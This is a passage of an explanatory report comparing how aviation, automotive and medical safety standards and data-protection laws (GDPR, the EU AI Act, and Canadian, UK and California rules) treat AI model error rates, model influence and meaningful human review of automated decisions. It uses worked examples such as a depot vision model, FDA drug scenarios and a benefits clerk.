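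EASA's framework was still incomplete in 2026. Its March 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2 (EASA, 2024). In June 2026 the agency proposed a new issue that adds Level 3, with comments open until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Separately, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, linked to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that these cover Levels 1 and 2, and that a second proposal in 2026 would apply them to particular areas of aviation. Both the new guidance and the first set of specifications were still proposals when EASA wrote its paper for the September conference.

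### Failure targets and required effort

Safety standards contain two kinds of requirement that are easy to confuse. A numerical failure target limits how often a function may fail, for example once in a million hours, and meeting it requires evidence about how the product performs. A requirement for development effort lists the analyses, reviews and tests that engineers must carry out, and they meet it by showing that they did that work.

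Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains that IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, bases its safety integrity levels on the probability of failure. Under ISO 26262, according to EE World Online, engineers calculate a probability of failure for hardware at ASIL B, C and D, but for software they follow tables of recommended methods. One method is a structural test called *modified condition/decision coverage*, which checks that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome on its own. A steering controller rated ASIL D can therefore have a calculated probability of failure for its circuits but not for its software.

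This split exists because hardware and software fail differently. Identical relays wear out at different times, so testing many of them reveals a failure rate. Software doesn't wear out but repeats an error whenever the conditions that trigger it arise, so its failure rate depends on how often they do. If the depot's vision model can't recognise people in rain capes, its error rate may be close to zero in a dry June and alarmingly high in a wet November, even though the software hasn't changed.

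Learned models make this harder because engineers train them on examples instead of writing a full specification, so there may be no agreed correct output in an unusual case. Operating conditions can also drift from those in the training data. According to TR 5469, extending the statistical assumptions used for random hardware failures to the conditions in which AI operates is a relatively new approach.

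Yet the error rate of a learned model is, in one respect, easier to measure than that of ordinary software. Anyone with enough correctly labelled pictures can count how many people the depot's model misses and get a valid estimate of its miss rate in conditions like those pictured. The standards therefore don't imply that a model's error rate is impossible to measure.

A better reason for leaving out a universal figure is that a tolerable rate depends on the number of decisions, the catch rate and the harm per error, which aren't known when a general standard is written. TR 5469 allows developers to include thresholds in their case for accepting a system, but they have to choose and justify the figures themselves. Medical regulators, who use similar risk matrices, face the same choice.

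### Does a careful process show that a model rarely errs?

Users of a standard that specifies only effort must assume that more effort produces safer software. The Department of Defense says that completing the required tasks increases confidence in the software and reduces the number of faults that could contribute to an accident. This is plausible for conventional programs, because many faults come from mistakes that a reviewer can find, such as a misunderstood requirement or an untested branch of code.

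Supporters of process evidence can extend the argument to machine learning, since developers of learned models also make mistakes that others can find. TR 5469 names incorrect labels as one of the main causes of errors in learning, and a model can't learn about situations missing from its data. An auditor could discover, for example, that nobody at the depot had photographed people in the rain. EASA argues that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it, so it asks for both test results and evidence of how developers selected and labelled the data.

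TR 5469 describes two ways to verify a learned model. Engineers can try to extract an understandable account of its behaviour, which is generally harder, or judge its safety indirectly from how developers built it. The indirect method is often more practical for complex neural networks.

The objection is that engineers learn much less from a completed task about a learned model than about a conventional program. They can usually trace each safety measure in a conventional program to particular code and test it separately, but the effects of training examples are mixed together in a neural network. Extra pictures of people in rain capes might make the depot's model worse at recognising people carrying boxes, and nobody could see this by inspecting the network. Even with the right examples in the data, the model may learn from them imperfectly.

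Some of the required tasks are also poorly suited to neural networks. At index 1, engineers must analyse the truck's code, but the code that runs a neural network may be short and correct while the errors lie in millions of learned parameters. Structural tests have a similar weakness. A typical image network runs almost the same sequence of calculations on every picture, so a few pictures can exercise nearly all the code without exposing many of the model's mistakes.

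The objection is convincing where numbers are concerned. Two teams could follow the same procedure with equal care and produce models with different error rates, and a reader couldn't tell from the records of their work which model was better. To show that rigour reliably lowers error, researchers would have to compare the measured performance of models built with more and less rigour. Even then, the result would be an average that might not apply to the next model.

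But process evidence can reveal gaps that a good test score hides. If the depot's test pictures all came from dry days, the model could score 99.9% and still fail in the rain. An auditor who examined how the team had collected the pictures would have a good chance of noticing. Process evidence can't supply an error rate, so it is best used to judge whether a measured rate can be trusted.

When engineers have no trustworthy error rate for a model, they can assume that it always fails and check whether the rest of the system is safe enough. Suppose someone is in the truck's path on one trip in 1,000, and the depot will accept one collision in 10 million trips. If the model is assumed to miss everyone, the scanners and bumper together may miss at most one person in 10,000. If tests showed that the model misses no more than 1% of people, and that its misses are independent of the other devices'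 failures, those devices could miss up to one person in 100. But that looser limit would be unsafe if heavy rain blinds the camera and the scanners together. Showing that an error rate is very low by testing alone can also take an impractical number of trials.

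## How do medical regulators match evidence to a model's influence?

Medical regulators ask for more evidence about a model when its output has more influence on a decision and when a wrong decision would do patients more harm. They usually leave it to the developer to propose an acceptable error rate, as engineering standards do.

### Influence and consequence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out this approach for medicines in a draft for public comment, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The draft applies to companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's *context of use*, meaning the model's exact role in answering that question and the role of other evidence.

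The company then rates two things. *Model influence* is how much the model's output contributes compared with the other evidence. *Decision consequence* is the severity and probability of a bad result from a wrong decision. The company must rate the consequence without regard to how it uses the model, so extra checks on the model can lower the influence but not the consequence. Together, these ratings give the *model risk*, which rises with either of them.

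FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and every participant in earlier trials was observed for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send low-risk participants home. The model would be the only basis for that decision, so its influence is high. Someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction somewhere they may not get proper treatment, so the consequence of a wrong decision is also high. Together, these make the model risk high.

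Drug B is an injectable medicine sold in vials that hold several doses. A vision model checks the fill level of every vial. The wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But before releasing a batch, the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials. FDA therefore rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

That low rating covers all of the model's errors, but it suits widespread ones better than isolated ones because sampling is much more likely to catch them. Suppose a batch contains 10,000 vials and staff measure 50 of them. If a faulty nozzle underfills a tenth of the batch and the model misses it, the sample has a 99.5% chance of including at least one underfilled vial. If only one vial is underfilled and the model misses it, the chance is 0.5%.

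The model's risk determines how much evidence the company must provide. FDA wants stricter acceptance criteria for high-risk models than for low-risk ones, and may ask for very little information about some low-risk models. It gives no numbers for these criteria. It expects test data to be independent of the development data and every performance estimate to come with a confidence interval.

If the evidence is insufficient, the company can strengthen it, add controls, change the model or give up the planned use. It can also bring in other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model. Suppose 50 participants in the Drug A trial would have the reaction, and the company will accept an average of 0.5 reactions at home. If the model decides alone, it can miss up to 1% of those participants. If doctors independently assess everyone and catch 80% of the model's misses, it can miss up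 to 5%.

The guidance is still a draft, and even final FDA guidance is normally not binding. FDA's website lists it as a draft, and the law firm Covington described it as one in a late August 2026 client note, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency has meanwhile lost its commissioner, Marty Makary, and its chief AI officer. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports doubts about who now leads its AI work, although the acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority.

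### A method borrowed from engineering simulations

FDA took the question of interest, the context of use and the model risk rating from V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' 2018 standard. The standard was written for physics-based models of medical devices, such as a simulation of the stresses in an artificial heart valve. A manufacturer might use that simulation alongside laboratory tests of real valves. The more those tests contribute to the decision, the less influence the simulation has.

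Borrowing from V&V 40 is reasonable for rating risk, because the harm from a wrong answer doesn't depend on what kind of model produced it. V&V 40 is less helpful for deciding what counts as good evidence, because a physics-based model rests on equations that engineers can check separately, while a learned model's accuracy depends heavily on its data. FDA took only the high-level concepts from V&V 40, and the rest of the draft covers matters such as how the company collected and labelled its training data and whether conditions in use might drift away from that data.

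The same method already appears in final guidance. FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) is the US edition of an international guideline on using computer models as evidence in drug development. It includes AI models, uses the same two ratings and credits V&V 40. When the ratings disagree, however, it allows the more important one to determine the model risk. A company that rates a model low on influence and high on consequence, as in the vial example, could then arrive at high risk instead of medium. Because two careful companies could classify the same model differently, M15 requires a justification for every rating.

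### The international matrix for medical software

Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can itself be a medical device. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a matrix for such software. It crosses the seriousness of the patient's condition with what the software's output is for:

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
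|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest potential effect on patients. Software *informs* when it offers options or background that will not trigger action in the near term. It *drives* management when it guides the next step, for example by identifying early signs of a disease or sorting patients by urgency. In the first column, the software in effect makes the decision, because someone or something acts on its output immediately or soon.

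The two axes carry similar weight. Software that lists treatment options for a stroke patient is in category II, and so is software that diagnoses a minor rash by itself. But the column depends on what the manufacturer says the output is for. If a hospital's doctors act at once on every "informing" output, the software has more influence in practice than its column indicates, but its category stays the same.

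FDA once considered using the forum's standards to regulate decision support. Its 2022 guidance dropped all discussion of them, according to the legal news site National Law Review. In August 2026, FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* brought back a similar grid. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that one axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output and the other has four levels of activity: giving information without directing anyone, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy.

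Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, reports that advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, even though the software only supplies text. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive, and software for patients may rank higher than software for clinicians because patients can't check the output.

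FDA stresses that the paper proposes no policy. Covington points out that it leaves open how much scrutiny each part of the grid would receive. Lenz's more basic complaint is that FDA doesn't explain how developers should derive acceptance criteria for a device whose outputs vary. Until it does, a company can place its device on the grid without knowing what error rate the device has to meet.

### Which decision-support software escapes regulation?

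Some software never reaches any of these grids, because US law excludes it from the definition of a medical device. It must meet four criteria, which Covington sets out:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns from other measuring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
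4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on it.

The first criterion keeps every image-reading model subject to FDA regulation, however closely a doctor supervises it. The other criteria can exempt a lot of software that works from records and test results.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance, gives FDA's current interpretation. FDA issued it on 6 January and replaced it with a new version on 29 January. The main change in January concerned software that gives a single recommendation. FDA still holds that such software fails criterion 3, but it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may suggest one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and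 past antibiotics.

FDA also considers how soon a predicted event would occur. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA would let a company sell this program without its review. If the same program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the company would need FDA's review before selling it. FDA doesn't say how short the time frame must be for a program to need review.

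In 2022, FDA discussed *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without adequately weighing other evidence, under criterion 3, and held that software for time-critical decisions failed that criterion. The 2026 guidance moves automation bias to criterion 4. FDA now considers the level of automation and the time pressure when it judges whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation.

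Lawyers disagree about what this changes. *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, an article on the legal publishing site JD Supra, argues that by walking back the two factors under criterion 3, FDA lets professionals use unregulated software in more ways. Gonzalez and Newberger think the move makes no practical difference, because software that fails any of the four criteria is a device. Covington also considers FDA's approach to urgent decisions unchanged. The law firm Polsinelli similarly warns in National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) that software for urgent decisions is still more likely to count as a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the analysis of time pressure as spread across both criteria rather than removed from one.

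The view that little has changed is more convincing, at least for urgent decisions. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, time-critical software fails both criteria in FDA's revised examples. The new tolerance for single recommendations doesn't help such software either, because it applies only when the software meets criterion 4. The rules may still have loosened slightly, since time pressure is now partly a factor to weigh, and a developer could argue that a nurse can check a simple recommendation in seconds.

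These factors also fit better under Criterion 4, because time pressure strongly affects whether anyone can review an output but has little bearing on whether the output is a recommendation.

### A device that works without a specialist

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a general practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months.

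Abràmoff and colleagues published the main trial that year. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. Existing staff took the photographs after a short training course, so the trial tested the whole procedure with the people who would carry it out in practice. For comparison, a specialist reading centre graded separate, more detailed images of the same eyes.

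The researchers fixed two thresholds in advance. *Sensitivity*, the share of people with more than mild retinopathy whom the system detects, had to exceed 85%. *Specificity*, the share of people without it whom the system correctly clears, had to exceed 82.5%. The system achieved about 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Only about 200 participants had the disease, so the margin of error for sensitivity is around five percentage points either way, and the true figure could be somewhat below 85%.

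Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have the disease. At 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the system refers 87 of them, along with 90 healthy people. It tells the other 823 to come back in a year, including 13 who have the disease. A specialist examines everyone it refers, so the 90 false positives take some time and cause some worry but shouldn't lead to treatment. Nobody checks the 13 false negatives until the next screening. Because a negative result leads directly to a year's delay, while a specialist reviews every positive result before treatment, there is good reason to demand high sensitivity.

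A miss rate of 13% is easier to defend for retinopathy, even with no human reader, because the disease often progresses slowly enough for the next screening to find it in time. Many people with diabetes also skip their yearly eye examination, so for them the alternative to the device is no check at all. The thresholds would be much harder to defend for a disease that kills within weeks.

FDA assessed OsteoDetect differently when it authorised the software a month later. OsteoDetect marks likely wrist fractures on X-rays, and a clinician still reads the image. The company supplied two studies of existing images. One tested the software alone on 1,000 X-rays. In the other, 24 clinicians read 200 cases and detected fractures more accurately with the software than without it.

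| | IDx-DR | OsteoDetect |
|---|---|---|
| Who interprets the image? | The software | A clinician, with the software's help |
| Main evidence | New patients at the sites of use | Existing images |
| Main comparison | Preset thresholds for the system | Clinicians with and without the software |

An assistant therefore has to improve on what clinicians already do, while a device that acts alone has to be accurate enough by itself. The assistant's evidence is easier to collect, but it has to cover how people respond to the software, which the IDx-DR trial did not need to measure. It also depends on clinicians reading as they would on a normal working day, and in a study they may check the software more carefully than they would at the end of a long shift.

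### Does a clinician who follows the model lower its influence?

The vial model's influence is low because the staff who measure the sample don't use the model's output. But a clinician who reads a model's recommendation before deciding adds evidence only if they examine the patient and reach their own view. If they agree just because the model recommended it, the decision rests on the model alone, even if it carries two signatures.

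Suppose a model misses 10% of cases of a disease and a clinician working alone misses 20%. If the clinician examines every patient before seeing the model's output, treats everyone whom either identifies, and errs independently of the model, the two together miss 2% of cases. If the clinician instead judges only one in ten of the model's negative results independently and accepts the rest, the clinician catches 8% of the model's misses rather than 80%, and the two together miss 9.2% of cases.

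A study that compared clinicians with and without this model could easily miss the problem. The software would look successful and would benefit patients, because clinicians would find 90.8% of cases with it and 80% without it. But this result would not justify a low influence rating, because almost all of the accuracy comes from the model. If the model deteriorated, clinicians would catch very few of its new mistakes.

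Criterion 4 of the legal test for decision support requires that the software be intended to let a professional review the basis for its recommendations. A developer can meet it with a clear explanation on the screen, without measuring how often professionals read the explanation or reject a wrong answer. This approach has a practical defence, because a regulator has to classify software before hospitals use it, and a trial of every minor program would cost more than many of the errors it prevented. That defence is weaker when errors have more serious consequences.

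It can also be sensible for a clinician to defer to a model. If the model misses 2% of cases and the clinician misses 20%, patients may be better off. That deference is a reason to test the model as if it acted alone, because patients then depend on its accuracy for protection. The EU's data protection supervisor reached much the same conclusion about operators who rely heavily on a system's suggestions.

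In its 2025 draft, FDA takes a step toward a better test. Where a human is in the loop, it asks companies to evaluate how the human and the AI perform together, as well as how the model performs alone. To support a claim of low influence, a company could also test cases in which the model is wrong and report how often clinicians still reach the right decision. Experiments on automation bias suggest that this share can be far lower than a clinician's job description implies. In the Drug A trial, having a doctor sign off each discharge would justify a looser limit on the model's misses only if the company had measured how many of those misses the doctor catches. Without that figure, the safe assumption is that the model's output still determines the decision by itself, so its influence is high.

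## When does the law count a decision as automated?

Data protection laws generally count a decision about a person as automated when nobody plays a meaningful part in making it, even if someone signs it. The law may then ban the decision, or give the person a right to an explanation or to have someone reconsider the outcome. Other rules, including the EU's AI Act, base most of their duties on what a system is used for, so an organisation can't avoid those duties by adding a human reviewer.

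To compare these laws, suppose a benefits office uses a model to assess claims for housing support. Each month the model recommends refusing 1,000 claims, and a clerk accepts 980 of these recommendations and overturns 20. She has the authority to overturn any of them and can open the full file, but she usually spends about a minute on each case and reads only the model's score and summary.

Either a good reviewer or a poor one could have the 98% approval rate. If 20 of the refusals were wrong and she overturned exactly those, she caught every error. If 100 were wrong and she overturned 20 of them, she caught only 20% of the errors, and 80 people wrongly go without support. A lawyer therefore also has to ask how she works.

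### The credit score that counted as a decision

A French law of 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing in decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The current EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them, such as the refusal of a social benefit, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

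Article 22 allows such decisions when a contract with the person requires them, when EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, and known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her credit score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection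 commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU held that it was if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It went through the three conditions in Article 22:

1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble mentions that a decision "may include a measure". The judges considered the concept broad enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan.
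2. *The decision must rest solely on automated processing.* Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically from personal data.
3. *It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.* The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore played a "determining role" and itself affected the person significantly.

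The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA's scoring would be mere preparation, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The applicant might therefore get no useful explanation from either, and the court saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

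Under the ruling, this kind of scoring is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies, even if the person scored doesn't object. Rijo reports that the European Commission later tried to change this reading of Article 22 as a prohibition. He also describes a second CJEU judgment, from February 2025, which requires organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must take that claim to the authority or court, and can't simply refuse to answer as SCHUFA did.

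How strongly a lender must draw on a score remains unclear. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of lenders' behavior. The judges did not need to decide whether 80% or 60% would have been enough.

The benefits clerk's 98% easily counts as "almost all cases". One difference is that the office both runs the model and makes the decision, so claimants don't face two companies that can each blame the other. But her approvals probably wouldn't take the refusals out of Article 22. In 2019, when the EU regulation still applied in the UK, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, advised that a decision doesn't fall outside Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

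The answer is less certain if the clerk examines every file and still agrees with the model 98% of the time. Read literally, "almost all cases" would cover her too. But her decisions might match the model's recommendations because the files show, for example, that a claimant's income is over the limit. A better test is how many claims she would have decided differently without seeing the recommendation. This is close to what FDA means by model influence, and the approval rate doesn't measure it.

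Regulators have an easier task when no one reviews the decision. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber nearly €825 million, the second-largest penalty under European privacy law according to *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them if ratings stayed low. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed.

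### The EU AI Act starts from the use

The AI Act lists uses that it treats as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

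- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating a claimant's documents.

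However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. *Profiling* means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation or reliability. The benefits model does this, so it can't use the exemption even if the clerk reads every file. A credit agency can't use it either. Without the profiling rule, the agency could have described its scores as "preparatory", the label that the CJEU rejected in SCHUFA.

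Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the benefits office gives its clerk only a minute per case, it may be breaching this duty. Under Article 22, the same time limit determines whether that article's duties apply at all.

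Article 14 is stricter about *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act doesn't require them to use different information, so both could make the same mistake from the same blurred picture. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate, and these are some of the areas where the technology is most likely to be used.

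Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a high-risk system's life. In the instructions for use, developers must state the system's level of accuracy and how they measured it.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applied yet in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, published on 24 July according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed them. *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, from the leasing industry association Leaseurope, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include the benefits model, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

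### Canada requires a human at the upper levels

Canada's federal government also bases duties on the possible impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment" of officials who make decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes cases where an officer makes the final decision.

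Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire, and the score determines one of four impact levels. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* takes into account how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them, along with rights, health and economic interests. As the Directive stood in April 2024, the levels worked as follows:

| Level | Typical impact | Who may make the final decision? | Special approval to operate |
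|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system | None |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system | None |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A human | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A human | Treasury Board |

Other duties grow with the level. At Level I, a department needs no outside review and its staff need no special training. At Level IV, the department must normally consult at least two experts and publish what they found. Staff must also take recurring courses, and the department must be able to verify that they did.

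If the benefits office were a Canadian federal department, the clerk's approval wouldn't remove any of these duties. At Level III or IV, the Directive requires "specific human intervention points" and a human final decision, so the office couldn't refuse a claim without her. But the Directive doesn't specify how much of the file she must read. A department could formally comply by having her approve each refusal after a minute's review, as long as it met the other requirements, such as training her to review and explain the system's operation.

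### The UK asks whether involvement was meaningful

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* changed the UK's version of Article 22, with effect from 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

The new law also relaxed the rules for decisions that count as automated. An organisation may make most significant decisions automatically if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The stricter limits apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. If the claims were for disability support, the office would need the claimant's explicit consent or a suitable legal basis in the public interest to decide them automatically.

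The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft of its guidance, says a person should review every decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome. The reviewer should be able to influence the decision, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. Spot checks are insufficient because they leave some decisions with no human involvement, and someone who only helped to design the system doesn't count as a reviewer.

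*Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO's work on recruitment, describes a similar case. Software marks job candidates red, amber or green, and a manager looks closely at the green ones but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager is trained and can see every answer.

By that reasoning, most of the 980 refusals the clerk approved are automated, but the refusals she overturned after reading the file are not, so one clerk can make both kinds of decision in the same hour. The bank's veto in the earlier example raises the same problem, because reviewers reach only half of the flagged payments in time. If blocking a payment significantly affected the customer, the blocks that nobody reached in time would be automated and the others might not be.

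The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The clerk's approve button alone would take every refusal out of that class. For law enforcement, the Act allows something like a later audit. For example, if telling the person would prejudice an investigation, the authority can omit the usual safeguards, provided it reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable.

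### California defines a reviewer in three parts

California's rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement, according to the definition quoted in *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Under that definition, a reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

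The state's privacy law generally doesn't cover government agencies, according to a fact sheet from its regulator, the CPPA, so the benefits office would be exempt. If the clerk instead rejected tenants for a large private letting company, she would probably fail the second part of the test, since she rarely looks beyond the score and summary. From 1 January 2027, the company would have to tell applicants about the technology and, unless an exception applied, let them opt out.

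The laws would then treat her as follows, assuming that she works for an organisation each one covers:

| Law | She reads only the score and summary | She examines every file |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Probably automated | Probably not automated |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk duties apply | High-risk duties apply |
| Canada's Directive | Duties apply | Duties apply |
| UK GDPR | Automated | Not automated |
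| UK intelligence services | Not automated | Not automated |
| California | Probably automated | Not automated |

### Why is there no permitted error rate?

None of these rules sets a maximum rate of wrong refusals for the office. The GDPR's preamble calls for measures to ensure that "the risk of errors is minimised", and the CJEU repeated the phrase in SCHUFA without adding a figure. The German law on credit scoring requires a scientifically recognised statistical method and demonstrably relevant data. Canadian departments must test for unintended bias, check that data are accurate and monitor outcomes, but they choose their own thresholds.

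The AI Act comes closest to setting an acceptable error rate, because it requires developers to declare an accuracy figure. But a single figure can mislead. The bank's fraud model was wrong on only 0.38% of all payments but on 68% of those it flagged. The benefits office would learn more from separate error rates for refusals and approvals.

Legislators have a practical reason not to set a permitted error rate, since the same law covers credit limits, job applications and housing. They also have a reason that doesn't apply to machinery. A claimant who meets the conditions is entitled to support, and an office can't justify a mistake in her case by saying it stayed within its permitted 1%. Rights to contest a decision fit this principle because they address her case rather than the average.

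But those rights protect only people who use them. If the clerk lets 80 wrongful refusals through and a quarter of those claimants successfully contest them, 60 people still go without support. An office that wants to reduce that number has to set its own limit on wrongful refusals and measure them. It could do this without treating any individual error as acceptable.

### Can a formal reviewer let an operator avoid its duties?

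When legal duties apply only to decisions made without a human, operators have an incentive to add one. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, commented on the ICO's draft guidance and warned of a "massive loophole" if the rules did not apply when people act solely on a system's conclusion. In the benefits office, reviewing each case for one minute would take about 17 hours a month. If that counted as meaningful involvement, the office could avoid the safeguards for automated decisions with very little staff time.

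Legislators and regulators reply that this kind of review doesn't count. The UK Parliament wrote "meaningful" into the statute, California specified what a reviewer must know and do, and the CJEU interpreted Article 22 broadly, partly to prevent circumvention. The ICO adds that employers can either involve someone meaningfully in every decision or automate and apply the safeguards.

Legally, this is a good answer to EPIC's point, but it depends on someone finding out what the reviewer does. The ICO found that most employers it dealt with believed their recruitment tools only supported decisions, while the evidence indicated that the tools were making them. Employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applicants. A rejected candidate is even less likely to discover that a manager only glanced at the application.

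Investigations are also slow. The Uber case concerned events between 2018 and 2022 and still had no final court decision in October 2026, although no reviewer's conduct was in dispute. The ICO wants organisations to record how a human was involved, which would make inspections easier. But a log of approvals would look much the same for a clerk who reads files and one who doesn't, unless it also recorded what the clerk opened and why she agreed. Even a detailed log wouldn't show her catch rate, and none of these tests requires the office to measure it.

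Under the Canadian and AI Act approach, an operator gains little by adding a nominal reviewer. But an office with a careful clerk has many of the same duties as one with a careless clerk, so it gets less legal benefit from paying for careful review. The UK approach lifts the safeguards when review is genuine, which encourages such review but also tempts operators to exaggerate how much of it takes place.

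The UK has reduced the temptation to present automated decisions as human ones by allowing most of the automated decisions that its old rule prohibited. Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that this removed people's right to meaningful human involvement in significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data are used. An office that admits its clerk simply approves the computer's decisions can now usually continue if it adds the required safeguards. Claimants may be told more honestly who decided, but they can no longer insist that a person examine their claim before a refusal takes effect.

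## How many model errors do human reviewers catch?

In controlled experiments, human reviewers have caught from less than a fifth to about four-fifths of a model's errors. They do best with errors they can check at a glance and worst with those that take expertise or knowledge of the rules to recognise. Errors are usually far more common in these experiments than in daily work. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so reviewers probably catch a smaller share in daily work than in the experiments.

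### Catch rates in experiments

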